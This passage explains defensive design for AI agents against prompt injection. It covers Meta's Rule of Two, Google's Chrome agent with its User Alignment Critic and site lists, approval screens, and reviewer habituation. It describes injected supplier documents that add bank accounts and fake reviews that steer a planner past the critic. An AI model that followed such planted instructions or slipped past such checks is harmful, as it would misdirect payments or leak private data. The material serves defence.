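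The answer can depend on what the agent would gain. Suppose A's price list has moved to another page on A's website. The assistant can follow the link without asking anyone, because the worst likely result is a wrong price, which it could have got from the old page too. If A's document instead gives a new bank account, the assistant shouldn't be able to add that account to its own permissions, however sensible the explanation. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company can't forbid such changes outright, and a person has to check them.

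Even permission to read more can be harmful. A mailbox search can supply the private data for a leak if the assistant has already read a supplier's instruction and can send something out.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns such combinations into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent working on its own should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
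- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

Meta describes three hypothetical agents. A travel assistant processes untrusted input and has access to private data, so a person confirms every booking or deposit. A research assistant processes untrusted input and can communicate externally, so it runs in a browser that isn't signed in to any of the user's accounts. An internal coding agent has access to sensitive systems and can change them, so filters admit only data from trusted authors.

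An agent's combination of permissions can also change partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. That ability has to be removed first because the web pages may have left an instruction in the agent's context.

The purchasing assistant has all three properties if it reads suppliers' documents, holds rival quotes, and sends messages or payments. Under the rule, the company then has to split the work between sessions or supervise it. The rule is easy to apply before anyone has written a detailed policy, but it treats a fixed enquiry and a large payment alike, since both fall under C. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answers.

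### Google's design for agents in Chrome

A browser agent almost inevitably has all three properties, because it reads strangers' pages while signed in as its user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google combines several checks.

The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, so an injection can influence it. Before each action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, much as Xiang and colleagues later recommended. If the critic rejects the action, the planner has to try again or return control to the user.

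Another check limits which websites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A component that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant. This would keep a recipe page from sending the agent to the user's bank. Google first released a simpler version with only the second list. To prevent leaks, ordinary software also blocks any web address the model has written unless it is a known public one.

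Google Cloud says the critic "instantly" vetoes a hijacked agent's action. This describes the intended behaviour, and Parker gives no figures for how often the critic catches an attack or blocks a legitimate action. The critic also has less context than the planner. If a user asks for a good printer and fake reviews lead the planner to a bad one, adding that printer to the basket still serves the stated goal.

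Chrome asks the user to confirm in three situations:

- before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites
- before it signs in with a saved password
- before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action

Software can apply the list of sites exactly, but recognising a consequential action is harder because a button labelled "Continue" might place an order. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

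### What the person has to see

Approval helps only if the person can recognise a bad request. Suppose the assistant wants to pay A's invoice using the new bank account. A request that reads "Pay Supplier A 9,200?" hides the one fact that matters. The company's software could show this instead:

| | |
|---|---|
| Payment | 9,200 to an account ending 4417 |
| Account registered for Supplier A | Ending 2086 |
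| Source of the new number | A PDF attached to Monday's email |
| Change to permissions | Adds a new payee account |

The software would take every line from the proposed payment, the vendor register and the mail system, and the model would write none of them. The employee could see what has changed and phone A on a number the company already has.

Sometimes the user has to supply information that no record contains. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise all urgent emails. Even a perfect model couldn't know whether the user means emails with a deadline or with a particular label. They suggest that the agent ask such questions at the start and learn from the answers, so that it interrupts less often later.

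### How much approval protects

Both Meta and Narisetty et al. warn of habituation, the tendency to stop reading requests before approving them, but neither gives a measurement.

The experiments don't fill the gap, because they assume how users behave instead of testing ordinary users. When Shi and colleagues added manual approval to Progent, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would refuse unrestricted payments and reject a malicious address. Approving everything gave a rate of 1.0%. A perfect reviewer could therefore improve the result on that benchmark by only one percentage point, because the model rarely proposed an expansion of permissions that let an attack through. The reviewer matters more when models make such proposals more often, as Motwani's memory experiment showed with a more careless simulated user.

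Without better evidence about how people handle approval requests, it seems sensible to ask them rarely and only about things they can check. In Progent's AgentDojo test, 6% of policy updates would have needed approval. At that rate, the purchasing assistant would send about three requests a day if it updated its policy 50 times, and an employee could reasonably read those. Asking about every tool call would produce far more requests, mostly about opening a document or reading a price.

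The company could ask for approval only for actions that add a payee or recipient, send private data outside, or can't be undone. Software could refuse anything that no employee would have reason to approve, such as a payment from the wrong company account, instead of asking an employee about it. To measure habituation among staff, the company could occasionally insert a test request with a wrong account number, with the payment itself disabled, and count how many people approve it.
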